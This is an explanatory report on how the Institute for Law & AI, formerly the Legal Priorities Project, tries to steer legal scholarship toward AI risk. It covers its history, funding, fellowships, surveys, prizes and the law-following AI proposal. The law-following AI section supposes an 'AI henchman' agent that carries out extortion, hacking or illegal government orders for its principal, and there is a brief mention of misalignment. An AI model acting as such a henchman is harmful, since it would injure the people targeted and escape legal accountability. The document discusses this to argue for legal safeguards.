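# How the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) Tries to Bring AI Risk into Legal Scholarship

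## Why LawAI set out to influence legal scholars

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that researches legal questions about artificial intelligence and advises governments and companies on them. Its staff work mainly from Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. Researchers at Harvard started it in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) to study how law could protect future generations, a broader subject than AI. Like many think tanks, LawAI briefs legislators and comments on bills. Since its first year, it has also tried to change what law professors and law students work on.

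LawAI's bet is roughly that legal scholarship can shape how lawmakers and judges respond to AI risk. A legislator who wants to regulate a dangerous technology, or a judge who hears the first lawsuit about one, seldom works out the law from nothing. Both rely on existing doctrines, definitions and proposals, which in the United States are often developed by law professors. If respected scholars have argued for years about who pays when an AI system causes a catastrophe, judges and officials can draw on that work instead of improvising an answer under pressure, and younger lawyers will have studied the question in class.

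### How legal scholarship works in the United States

In most academic fields, a journal's editors send a manuscript to experts before accepting it. American law reviews mostly skip this step. Each belongs to a law school, whose students choose and edit the articles. The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026) describes a literature of online drafts and student-selected articles "with no expert peer review". The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public, so it has an interest in making this point, but few law professors would dispute the description.

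An author may also send one article to dozens of law reviews at the same time, which journals in most other disciplines forbid. Once a law review makes an offer, the author can tell more prestigious ones about it and ask them for a quick decision. Staff at the Legal Priorities Project also submitted to several reviews at once, and its annual report for 2022 listed one paper as accepted at several general law reviews and still under review at others. Readers short of time treat the journal's name as a sign of quality, and publishing in the main review of a leading law school helps a scholar to get hired and promoted. Young scholars therefore take a career risk if they write about a subject, even an important one, that they expect only less prestigious journals to accept.

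Many future professors first spend a year or two in a temporary post, often as a Visiting Assistant Professor (VAP), where they do some teaching and have plenty of time to write. They then apply for permanent jobs on the strength of their articles and research plans. They may keep working on the subject they choose in those years for much of their careers, so anyone who wants more professors to work on AI risk has reason to reach them early.

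Law review articles reach courts when lawyers cite them in briefs, and when judges' clerks, many of whom edited law reviews a year or two before, look for them because statutes and precedents don't settle a question. Professors also testify to legislative committees and help to draft bills. The Unjournal's *Legal scholarship*, a call for lawyers to help it expand into the field, argued that legal research directly affects how legislators write laws and how courts decide cases, as well as what students read. *On Legal Scholarship* (West and Citron, 2014) describes critics who think that professors produce expensive work that hardly anyone reads and should teach instead. Both views could be right, because the typical article may change nothing while a few give a whole field its concepts. An organisation that wants to establish one subject needs only a few influential articles.

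### From a student group to a proposed field

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018. Effective altruists use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Christoph Winter, a law professor at ITAM in Mexico City who also had a post at Harvard, was leading LPP when it introduced itself to that movement in August 2020. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. LPP dated its beginning to late 2019 and became a registered non-profit in 2020. The history on LawAI's website today starts in 2019 and leaves out the effective altruism group.

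The founders wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as a field. Its researchers would ask which of the world's problems legal scholars should work on, then do the legal research on them. At the launch, the founders named four such problems: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. They also considered setting up a centre at a leading British or American law school within two years, which gives an idea of how academic they meant the project to be.

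Winter and nine colleagues published the full argument in January 2021 in a research agenda, *Legal priorities research* (Winter, 2021). *Legal priorities research* started from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because of new technologies, the existence of future generations now depends on people alive today. Future people cannot vote, and neither politics nor markets represent their interests, so Winter and his colleagues concluded that the law had to change. They also argued that because some risks are far greater than others, a scholar's choice of subject may matter more than anything else about the work, yet legal scholars had given little thought to how they choose. The agenda therefore listed projects for anyone to take up in AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research" on how to set priorities. Space governance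 and animal law were reserve topics. Climate change was no longer on the main list, although LPP later prepared a chapter on its extreme forms.

Much of this rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, or the main one. Winter did not think the method required longtermism. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, he said scholars could rank problems by other values as long as they stated their assumptions. LPP's own application of longtermism to law was called legal longtermism.

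The same interview helps explain why LPP looked to scholars and courts when most people with its concerns looked to legislatures. Winter pointed out that future generations have no lobby and that other longtermist organisations were already working on legislators. Courts in liberal democracies, he said, are supposed to protect groups that lose out in elections, though he called this an open question. He also thought that people rushed to propose new rules for AI without checking what existing law required. He gave the example of endangerment law, under which some legal systems punish a person who sets fire to an empty house because someone could have been inside. He suggested that a developer who builds transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did) without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong may already have committed a similar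 offence. A court could not use this suggestion until legal scholars had worked through the doctrine.

LPP's members also preferred a small expert audience because they tended to worry that "going broad" would politicise existential risk and undermine their way of setting priorities. They looked for problems that were large, neglected and tractable, then worked backwards from the goal to the most promising tactic, whether or not it required a lawyer. This account comes from John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), for which he observed 59 of LPP's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people in LPP and the wider movement. Bliss, a law professor, tells readers that he came to agree with much of what he was studying and took part in LPP's strategy discussions. This is a reason to discount his praise, but he was well placed to report what the members believed.

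### The revision of 2023

People who choose tactics this way will drop one when their estimates change, and LPP's staff did so early. According to Bliss, they spent their first year on the agenda and on a network of students and young lawyers, then turned to policy advice, mostly about AI, in their second. They formed a litigation team, hiring a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer, but it too was soon mainly advising on proposed laws and regulations.

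The larger change came in May 2023, when the Legal Priorities Project announced in its 2022 annual report that it was revising its theory of change, its account of how its work should lead to the result it wanted. The staff now expected transformative AI much sooner than they had when they wrote the agenda. This alone was a problem for the original plan, because a strategy that relies on journals and academic careers takes many years to work.

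ChatGPT and GPT-4 had meanwhile made law professors and policymakers take AI seriously. LPP hoped some of them would pay attention to misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It worried that others might recognize how powerful the technology was but ignore misalignment and lock in harmful policies. AI governance researchers had also begun to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests for new models and controls on computing power, and lawyers would have to work out the details.

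Longtermism, by contrast, had become a liability. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk, and the scandal damaged the reputation of the ideas he had paid to promote. LPP found legal academics and policymakers less receptive to openly longtermist work. It also said it was leaving the subject because further research would bring diminishing returns, since it had already done so much to show that legal protection for future generations is common sense. That claim is hard to reconcile with LPP's admission that the same audience had become less receptive, and LPP was judging its own success in a document that also asked for donations.

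LPP then made AI the main focus of its research. It also gave more attention to American law, because if transformative AI was coming soon, a company in the United States would probably build it. LPP now wanted to study, for example, the free-speech protections that AI developers might invoke and the Supreme Court's limits on what agencies may regulate without clear authority from Congress. The staff also planned more reports and primers, which they could tailor to a particular official's needs and finish faster than a journal article.

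LPP cut what it called "field-building inspired research". Field-building means increasing the number of people who work on a subject and the posts, meetings and publications that support them. LPP had chosen some of its research partly for that purpose, and gave as examples an encyclopedia entry on legal longtermism and its surveys of law professors. In one survey, Winter and Martínez asked legal academics how well the law protects people living at different times in the future, and how well it should. For people living more than a century from now, respondents put actual protection at about a third of the ideal. Such a finding can show a hesitant professor that colleagues already consider the subject legitimate, though it doesn't settle any legal question. Such research takes effect slowly, as a profession changes its mind, and LPP explained that it had planned this work for a world with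 longer AI timelines.

LPP kept its fellowships and similar programmes because it needed people who could do the new work, on its own staff or at other organisations, and had trouble finding them. It advertised four senior research posts in early 2022 and received 79 applications, but made only one hire because most applicants were unfamiliar with the issues it worked on. A fellow was also more likely than an encyclopedia entry to be useful within a summer.

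The revision also introduced LPP's "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which holds that most of a law's effect on society may depend on how it works in a handful of extreme situations. On this view, one can compare two bills by asking which would do more to prevent a specific AI disaster, and LPP proposed to try putting such questions to forecasters. It admitted that the approach might fail, and expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis.

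### LawAI today

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) became the Institute for Law & AI some time after May 2023, when it was still publishing under its old name; LawAI's own history gives no date. According to that history, the founders looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that rigorous research on it was lacking. The wording of the mission changed too. LPP wrote of existential risk and the flourishing of future generations, while LawAI promises to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law", which a reader can accept without any view about the far future.

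According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and has three research teams:

- US Law and Policy studies what powers regulators have or need, how governments could use computing power as a point of control, and how liability and insurance law will treat AI. Its members also draft model legislation and brief congressional staff.
- EU Law concentrates on the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. With the University of Cambridge it publishes a commentary on them, the kind of reference work that European lawyers consult to interpret a statute.
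- Legal Frontiers develops ideas for problems that legislators have not reached yet, among them law-following AI, the proposal to design AI agents so that they obey human laws.

LawAI counts more than 30 publications for 2025 but does not say how many are scholarship. The ones it chose to feature suggest a division of labour between its teams. The American team's were mostly policy reports and commentary, while Legal Frontiers' included an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, another due in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, and a book from Oxford University Press. LawAI's original plan to influence legal scholars is still most clearly visible in Legal Frontiers, which expects its impact to come "mostly not from our own work" but from scholars and practitioners who take its ideas further.

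LawAI still has close ties to law schools. Winter is now an assistant professor at Cambridge, and eight of LawAI's twelve research affiliates hold posts in law schools. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) argued for AI safety law as a field of scholarship, and a year or two later LawAI listed six of its eight authors as affiliates or visiting fellows. This overlap does not show who persuaded whom, but it makes the article weak evidence of interest outside LawAI's circle.

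The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) at first got its money, like its ideas, from the effective altruism movement. Before its public launch, it raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of the donor adviser Effective Giving. In 2022 it spent about $1.1 million and raised about $1.3 million. It acknowledged that it depended mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers, some of which had recently cut back, and said it wanted to avoid relying on a handful of donors.

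Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, lists three grants to LPP on its website: $170,000 for general support, $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI, and $34,000 for research on litigation in South Asia. The last of these dates from February 2023, according to the *Legal Priorities Project* page on the site of Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. Together the grants come to $279,000, about a quarter of what LPP spent in 2022 alone. By 2025 LawAI's expenses had reached $5.1 million, about 71 per cent of which went on staff. LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors but names none, so outsiders cannot tell from its accounts whether it has escaped the dependence that worried LPP in 2023.

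## Recruiting and training students and future professors

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) began training researchers before its official launch. It chose six people from 72 applicants for its first Summer Research Fellowship in 2020, and 15 from 148 in 2021. It looked for graduate law students, doctoral candidates and postdocs. Fellows received a stipend and spent eight to ten weeks on a research project under someone more senior. In 2021, José Villalobos explored whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk, Daniel Bertram studied legal responses to extreme climate change, and Marta Kartawik worked on the economic regulation of AI, including what competition agencies could do.

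The fellows proposed most of these topics themselves, as LPP had encouraged applicants to do. LPP later decided that future fellows would choose from a list it drew up with partner organisations, so that officials would be more likely to use the results. This probably made the research more useful, but young academics may be less likely to spend a career on a question someone else proposed.

### The Summer Institute of 2022

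In 2022 LPP tried a shorter programme for people who knew less about its ideas. The Legal Priorities Summer Institute was a week of talks, debates and workshops in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. The Legal Priorities Project received 473 applications, and 402 of the applicants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. So the Institute did attract the people it was meant for, but most of the places went to others:

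| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applied | Took part | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More | 71 | 21 | 30% |
| All applicants | 473 | 35 | 7.4% |

Applicants who already knew the ideas were more than eight times as likely to take part in Oxford as those who didn't. If LPP had chosen the 35 participants at random from the applicants, about 30 would have been new to the ideas.

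This doesn't prove that LPP preferred people who agreed with it. Nearly half of all applicants were undergraduates, and the newcomers may have had less experience or weaker reasons for applying. LPP may also have thought that a week in Oxford would do more for someone ready to change career than for someone merely curious. But people who already know the ideas are more likely to enter the field without help, so a programme that favours them gets more reliable participants but changes fewer minds. LPP wrote that its events had interested many people outside the longtermist community, and the applications support this. It also admitted that it had lacked the staff to follow up properly with participants and other applicants, who included 388 newcomers who did not get a place.

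Only 29 of the applicants were studying for a JD, the three-year graduate degree that most American lawyers hold. JD students edit the American law reviews, and most future American law professors will come from this group. The low number isn't surprising, since LPP was recruiting worldwide at the time and 94 applicants came from Oxford alone, but it means the Institute was a poor way to reach the American legal academy.

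The Institute's successor, LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, had a narrower audience of American lawyers, law students and academics. It had room for about 90 of them over four days in Virginia, with travel costs covered. LawAI also planned a two-day *Summer School on Law-Following AI* in Cambridge that June for 10 to 15 students and recent graduates. The school came just before a research workshop on the same subject, and newcomers could apply to both with one form.

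LPP had a much cheaper way to find newcomers. From late 2021 it paid students at ITAM, Winter's university in Mexico City, about $1,500 to run a semester-long reading group on longtermism and effective altruism. It supported four student initiatives, and by its own count at least two organisers who had been new to longtermism went on to paid work in the effective altruism movement in Latin America. Four initiatives are too few to compare with the Institute, and LPP did not report that either organiser became a legal scholar.

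### The shortage of senior researchers

LPP also needed people who could supervise the beginners. In early 2022, 79 people applied for its four senior posts, including three full professors, seven associate professors and 28 assistant professors or their British and Australian equivalents. But LPP made only one offer, to Matthijs Maas, who had been one of its summer fellows the year before. Another 59 researchers sent a general expression of interest, and LPP hired none of them.

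LPP said that senior academics seldom knew the subject. If so, it could get senior researchers only by training them, as it did with Maas, or by waiting for other organisations to do it. The shortage has eased since then. At the end of 2025 LawAI listed five senior research scholars and two senior research fellows on its team, although some of the new posts are short-term. In 2026 it advertised a one-year *(Senior) Research Scholar* job in EU law at $100,000 to $175,000. LawAI still pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate for certain jobs, and it planned to hire a director of talent to look for people around the world.

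### Today's seasonal fellowships

The Summer Research Fellowship now has three tracks, one for each of LawAI's research teams, and since 2026 there has been a winter fellowship too. These are the programmes that LawAI has advertised for 2027:

| Programme | Dates | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, EU Law | 1 February to 9 April | Cambridge | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for relocation |
| Summer, US | 14 June to 20 August | Washington, DC | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for relocation |
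| Summer, Legal Frontiers | 14 June to 20 August | Mostly remote | $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU |
| Summer, EU Law | 28 June to 3 September | Cambridge | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for relocation |

An American fellow who moves to Washington earns $30,000 in ten weeks. LawAI has raised its pay quickly from the $1,500 a week it gave fellows on the American track in the winter of 2026.

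Applications for the summer close on 29 January. Candidates fill in a form that takes about 20 minutes, then answer questions in their own time about how they see AI developing and what it means for law and society. Those who advance talk to a researcher for up to 45 minutes. On the European track, LawAI may use AI tools to help review applications, but its staff make the decisions. The American and European tracks are for people with legal training. For Legal Frontiers, LawAI also considers exceptional economists, computer scientists, historians and others. No track requires earlier research on AI, though the questions about its future may favour applicants who have already thought about it.

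Fellows agree on a project with a mentor. They may write a law review article or a policy report, or help with LawAI staff's ongoing research, and some help advise policymakers. On the European track, the team's priorities shape the choice of topic, and one fellow in 2025 worked on LawAI's commentary on the AI Act. Fellows on the American track have considerable freedom over what they produce, but LawAI strongly encourages them to spend the summer in Washington because much of the value comes from being close to the policy community there. A future professor can use the summer to draft an article, but it prepares fellows equally well for a job in government.

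LawAI's annual report lists 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Elsewhere it gives 4,971 for 2025 and calls this a 6.8-fold increase, which is correct if the starting point is 638. The 4,971 therefore probably covers only the summer fellowship, and the other 1,118 applications were probably for the first winter fellowship, which had an October deadline. Some of the growth may come from people who applied more than once, since LawAI now lets candidates try for several tracks with a separate form for each. The report does not give the number of fellows, but unless LawAI took on about 600, the programme has become much harder to get into than it was in 2021, when one applicant in ten succeeded.

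### A fellowship for future law professors

In 2026 LawAI advertised the Law & AI Academic Fellowship, for people who want to become law professors in the United States. LawAI will pay fellows $130,000 a year for two years, possibly three, to write articles for law journals and prepare for the academic job market. An academic affiliated with LawAI will mentor each fellow. Near the end of the fellowship, other affiliates will hold practice interviews and comment on the fellow's application papers. Fellows can also employ LawAI's seasonal fellows as research assistants. Applications closed on 31 July 2026, and LawAI does not seem to have announced the first fellows yet.

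LawAI presents the fellowship as an alternative to being a Visiting Assistant Professor (VAP), and it pays far more than most law schools seem to. Duke Law School's *Visiting Assistant Professor Program* (2025) offers $70,000 a year for two or three years. New England Law in Boston was offering its faculty fellows $90,000, according to The Faculty Lounge's *New England Law Seeks Faculty Fellows* (2026).

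LawAI's fellows also don't have to teach. A VAP at Duke teaches one course a year, and fellows at the University of Illinois teach one each semester, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Illinois Law Seeks VAP's* (2025). A fellow who doesn't teach has more time to write but gets no classroom experience to show schools that are hiring. LawAI recognizes this and offers to help fellows find courses to teach, but doesn't promise to find them.

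The colleagues that a visiting assistant professor (VAP) has at a law school are harder for LawAI to replace. At Duke, VAPs have offices among the permanent professors, attend their workshops and present at least one paper to them. They can learn informally what a hiring committee will ask, and a professor who has watched them for two years can recommend them to friends elsewhere. LawAI's fellows will mostly work remotely, though they must spend at least a month each year with its staff, and LawAI encourages them to arrange a stay at a university. Not every VAP gets good support either. Leandra Lederman, a law professor at Indiana University, has written a guide to what VAPs need and when their schools should provide it. TaxProf Blog's *VAPs and Fellowships* (2025) introduced the guide by noting that these posts differ in many ways, including length, teaching and salary.

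The market the fellows will enter is small. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who tracks new appointments, counted 105 tenure-track hires at 75 American law schools in 2025–26, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026). The average for the previous four years was 122. If LawAI placed three fellows in a year, they would make up about 3 per cent of new tenure-track hires, a noticeable share for a think tank focused on a single subject.

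According to Leiter Reports' *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026), graduates of six law schools take up to half of the new posts in many years. LawAI looks for much the same things as hiring committees, such as top grades, a judicial clerkship, law review experience and publications, so many of the people it picks could probably have become professors anyway. The fellowship may have more effect on what they write about, since it removes the risk of choosing an unfashionable subject in the years when they most need to impress.

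LPP kept its fellowships in 2023 when it shifted towards reports and primers, which are quicker to produce than journal articles. The Academic Fellowship will be slow to add professors, since a fellow who starts in late 2026 and stays for two years probably won't become a professor before 2028. LawAI won't have to wait that long for articles, because fellows will spend most of their time writing them.

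### Who pays, and what fellows may write

Judges and legislators listen to law professors partly because they assume that nobody has paid for their conclusions. LawAI takes positions on bills and relies on donors it doesn't name. If such an organisation chooses young scholars, pays them for two years and coaches them for interviews, it may reduce the independence that makes professors worth persuading. This can happen without anyone giving an order, because fellows know who employs them and may want a third year, a reference or an invitation to the next workshop.

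LawAI raises the problem itself in the advertisement, and its written commitments are fairly strong. It promises that outside funders will not direct or veto the fellows' research or influence which fellows it selects. Fellows alone choose their questions, methods and conclusions. They don't need LawAI's approval to submit articles to journals, and they may criticise LawAI and its funders. They don't have to work for LawAI's consulting clients and can ask to be kept away from that work altogether. Like other staff, fellows must sign an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property, but it will cover their scholarship only if that scholarship contains confidential information.

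These promises apply only once LawAI has chosen the fellows, partly for how well their research interests match its own. LawAI expects AI to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and asks whether a candidate's interests are "well-scoped to address changes of this magnitude". A scholar who thinks that AI is an ordinary technology, and that warnings of catastrophe distract from everyday harms, would have trouble passing. LawAI would then have little need to interfere with the fellows' conclusions, because few fellows would be likely to reach conclusions it disliked.

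Law schools also hire by subject. New England Law, for example, was particularly interested in people who could teach property, tax or intellectual property. But a school hiring a tax scholar doesn't usually require candidates to hold a particular view of how important tax will become. In LawAI's favour, it welcomes a broad range of subjects, from labour law to antitrust, and methods that include both conservative legal thought and critical legal studies, a left-wing tradition. Someone can also expect AI to transform society and still oppose most regulation of it. The first few fellows' articles will be better evidence of how open the fellowship is to different views than its advertisement is.

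The ban on influence also covers only external funders. LawAI discloses in a footnote that some of its employees have donated to it and may have a say in hiring. That exception is small, and LawAI deserves credit for disclosing it. A bigger gap is that LawAI itself will judge whether it has kept its promises and whether a fellow's performance deserves a third year.

### What alumni did next

The best-documented careers belong to people who stayed close to the organisation. Maas, the one senior hire of 2022, still works at LawAI and has published a book with Oxford University Press. Villalobos also joined LPP's staff after his fellowship and now leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Cecil Abungu, a fellow in 2020, founded his own fellowship in Nairobi. LPP listed Janna Tay among former staff and participants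 who had started their own initiatives, in her case a working group on law and AI. She later left private practice for LawAI and co-wrote its article on law-following AI in the *Fordham Law Review*.

Colin Bradley, a fellow in 2021, had the most conventional academic success. According to the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review* each accepted an article he had worked on during the fellowship. Few young scholars have articles accepted by both. But the Stanford article was about how to count people when drawing electoral districts, and neither title mentions AI or existential risk, so although LPP helped a talented scholar, it's unclear whether it drew him to its subject.

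More recent alumni have mostly gone into policy. Two of LawAI's former research scholars, who were staff and not seasonal fellows, joined the European AI Office in 2025, and LawAI expected two more scholars and a former summer fellow to follow in 2026. It doesn't name any of the five. LawAI's report for 2025 features three alumni, none of whom is a law professor. Alexandra Jumper, a former State Department lawyer, and Madalina Nicolai, who had worked on technology policy in Brussels, now work for LawAI. Henry Thompson is an assistant professor of economics at the University of Mississippi. Some fellows were law professors before they came, and LawAI says some others went into academia, but it doesn't say how many alumni have since found a post in a law school.

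It is also hard to know what difference the programmes made. Jumper had a Harvard law degree and two clerkships with federal judges before her fellowship, and would have had plenty of career options without it. LawAI receives thousands of applications a year, enough to compare its fellows with applicants it nearly accepted, but it has not published such a comparison.

Participants rated their willingness to recommend the 2022 Institute at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and fellows on the European track gave theirs 9.6 in 2025. These scores show that people enjoyed the programmes and found them useful at the time. LPP learned more by asking Institute participants four months later what had come of it. One had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Another had become a research assistant to a barrister and a professor, and now planned to do postgraduate research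 in law and technology before going into practice or politics. The answers are anonymous and LPP published only some of them, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 35 participants changed direction or whether the changes lasted.

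## Producing scholarship and drawing professors into it

Fellowships and summer institutes mainly reach people who haven't settled on a subject yet. Most law professors already have one, and they are unlikely to take up another just because a think tank asks them to. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), and later LawAI, therefore wrote scholarship that professors might want to answer, and offered them prizes, conferences and affiliations.

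### The survey of legal academics

The first paper in LPP's working paper series was *Protecting Future Generations: A Global Survey of Legal Academics*, by Winter and his co-founder Eric Martínez. They questioned 516 academics at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world. According to Riley Harris's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, 88.6 per cent of the respondents were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal.

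Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protected various groups and how much it should. The shortfall was bigger for people living more than a century from now than for any other group in the survey, including animals and the environment. Respondents wanted these future people to get about as much protection as they thought living people already had, and wanted living people to get even more.

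*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) also reports that 74.5 per cent of respondents agreed that there were predictable and feasible ways for law to influence the future 100 or more years from now, and 40.9 per cent agreed when the period was 1,000 or more years from now. Fifty-one per cent saw a reasonable basis in existing law for lawsuits on behalf of people living more than a century from now. Only a handful of courts have ever allowed such a suit, according to *Protecting Future Generations*, an Environmental Law Institute blog post about the survey.

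Numbers like these could reassure professors who feared that their colleagues would find the subject eccentric. Bliss cited the survey as an early sign that the legal profession might be receptive. Martínez and Winter, who had found similar views among more than 1,000 American adults, called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate". They concluded that legal longtermists could spend less effort persuading people and more turning shared principles into policy.

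The survey can't support that much. Respondents could give every group a high score without deciding who should pay for the protection or which group should come first. The answers also depended on the wording. Of the respondents, 74.5 per cent thought that law could predictably influence the world a century from now, but 86 per cent thought that environmental law, which is only a part of law, could. Winter told Hear This Idea that this was one of the funniest results. He and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific claim more likely than a general claim that it implies.

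For an organisation that now works only on AI, the answers about particular problems were less encouraging:

| Problem | Respondents who saw feasible, predictable legal ways to influence it over 100 years or more |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 84% |
| Animal welfare | 78% |
| Space governance | 74% |
| Global poverty | 74% |
| Nuclear war | 66% |
| Synthetic biology | 65% |
| Artificial intelligence | 56% |

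AI came last. Winter thought professors might be more confident about climate change because people know much more about how to limit it than about how to align AI. The Environmental Law Institute post used the survey to encourage climate litigation and mentioned AI only in passing. So the survey probably did more to make future generations a respectable subject than it did for AI risk.

### Prizes and a conference

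In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project offered experts up to ten prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for essays on how American agencies should account for catastrophic and existential risks in cost-benefit analysis. The White House was revising Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, for the first time in more than a decade. Each entry had to include wording that officials could put into the circular, and finalists could win another $10,000 if the new version cited them or adopted their language.

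LPP also wanted to influence what academics would write later, reasoning that researchers tend to return to subjects they have written about and that they notice what their colleagues take seriously. The judges were part of this plan, since respected people giving their time would show that they thought the topic mattered. LPP recruited two law professors, Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard and Arden Rowell of Illinois, along with Rich Theroux, a retired economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. The entries were anonymous, and LPP's staff took no part in judging them.

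Six papers won prizes. Two second prizes went to Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, established law professors who had already written extensively about regulation and environmental risk. The competition got them to apply that expertise to LPP's question, which was roughly its purpose. The $30,000 first prize went to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, whose essay grew out of his summer fellowship at LPP the year before. Anonymous judging makes favouritism unlikely, but LPP had already drawn him into the subject without a prize.

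LPP disclosed in its announcement that the prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which made the grant on the recommendation of LPP co-founder O'Keefe and a second person whom LPP did not name. FTX collapsed less than four months after the entry deadline.

LPP also held what it called the first conference on longtermism and the law, in Hamburg in June 2022. Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, who co-hosted it, had the idea after taking part in LPP's 2021 summer fellowship. Thirty people attended. Verfassungsblog, an academic site that many European constitutional lawyers read, then published some of the contributions as an online symposium. The symposium reached lawyers who didn't share LPP's assumptions. One reader replied to Martínez and Winter that legislators could not define a failure to secure the future precisely enough for courts to enforce.

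Eight months later, the Legal Priorities Project asked participants what had come of the conference. One reported that a paper on human rights and AI safety, revised after feedback in Hamburg, would appear in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Another was finishing a doctorate and had added some longtermist ideas to the introduction, a few chapters and the footnotes, without fundamentally changing the research. That is a realistic effect for a short conference to have on a nearly finished project.

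### What LPP published in 2022

With the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, LPP had seven papers accepted in 2022. It considered this much more than a typical group of legal academics of that size would produce. But five were book chapters. Maas had done most of the work on two of these before he joined, and Martínez and Winter wrote the other three, on how people think the law should treat future generations.

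The two journal articles on LPP's list were a philosophy paper about AI judges, in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, and Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. *Existential Advocacy*, which was about LPP, was therefore the only one of the seven due in a law journal. General law reviews had also accepted the survey of academics, which LPP didn't count among the seven. A professor who followed the main American law reviews would have seen very little of LPP's work that year.

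By then Bliss, who had first come to LPP to study it, was doing a one-year residency there as a senior research fellow. Such affiliations cost an organisation little, and they give professors colleagues to talk to about a subject their own law schools may ignore. LPP also made Noam Kolt, now at the Hebrew University, a research affiliate in 2022. Peter Salib of the University of Houston is now a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, and its page *Prof Peter N. Salib* lists two research articles he published in the summer of 2026, *A Thousand AI Constitutions* and *AI Nationalization*.

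Salib also advises the Center for AI Safety, holds a visiting post at the Forethought Institute and co-directs the Center for Law & AI Risk. If other scholars hold as many posts, adding up each organisation's affiliates will overstate the size of the field. An affiliation also doesn't show that LawAI changed what someone works on, since LawAI has good reason to approach people who are already interested in AI risk.

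### The case for law-following AI

LawAI's most sustained effort to start a debate among professors has been its proposal for law-following AI. O'Keefe first set out the idea in a series of forum posts, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, 2022), which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI. He presented it as a way to improve the long-term future of AI.

The academic version, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *Fordham Law Review* three years later. Three of its four authors worked at LawAI, and the fourth, Ketan Ramakrishnan, teaches law at Yale. *Law-Following AI* is mainly about threats to life, liberty and the rule of law, which concern lawyers whatever they think about the far future.

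They start from the fact that law works by directing human beings. Even laws that regulate companies or governments work through the people who act for them. An AI agent that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert would weaken this arrangement, because it could carry out extortion or break into a computer system without a person taking each step.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent designed only to do what its principal wants, which they call an "AI henchman", would have neither reason to refuse. Victims could try to sue afterwards, but immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, and to require that agents in high-stakes settings be built to refuse both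 illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. Such an agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights.

Earlier scholars had usually pictured programmers translating a few legal rules into code, and doubted this could work for the many laws that are vague. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer that AI systems can now read ordinary legal texts, look up changes to them and reason about how they apply. In hard cases, an agent could consult a lawyer.

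The authors also explain why an agent should follow the law instead of moral principles chosen by its developer. Democratic legislatures have approved many laws, while nobody elected the developer. Laws are also written down, and courts can settle disagreements about them. The argument is strong in a functioning democracy but much weaker where the government makes unjust laws and controls the courts.

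The article ends with a research agenda, and its authors say they hope to "catalyze a field". *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is a short version for policy readers, published on the legal website Lawfare. The *ALI Adviser*, a site of the American Law Institute (ALI), posted the article's abstract with a link. The ALI writes the Restatements, summaries of the law that American judges often consult, so the posting may have reached useful readers, though it isn't an endorsement.

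### The workshops and their proceedings

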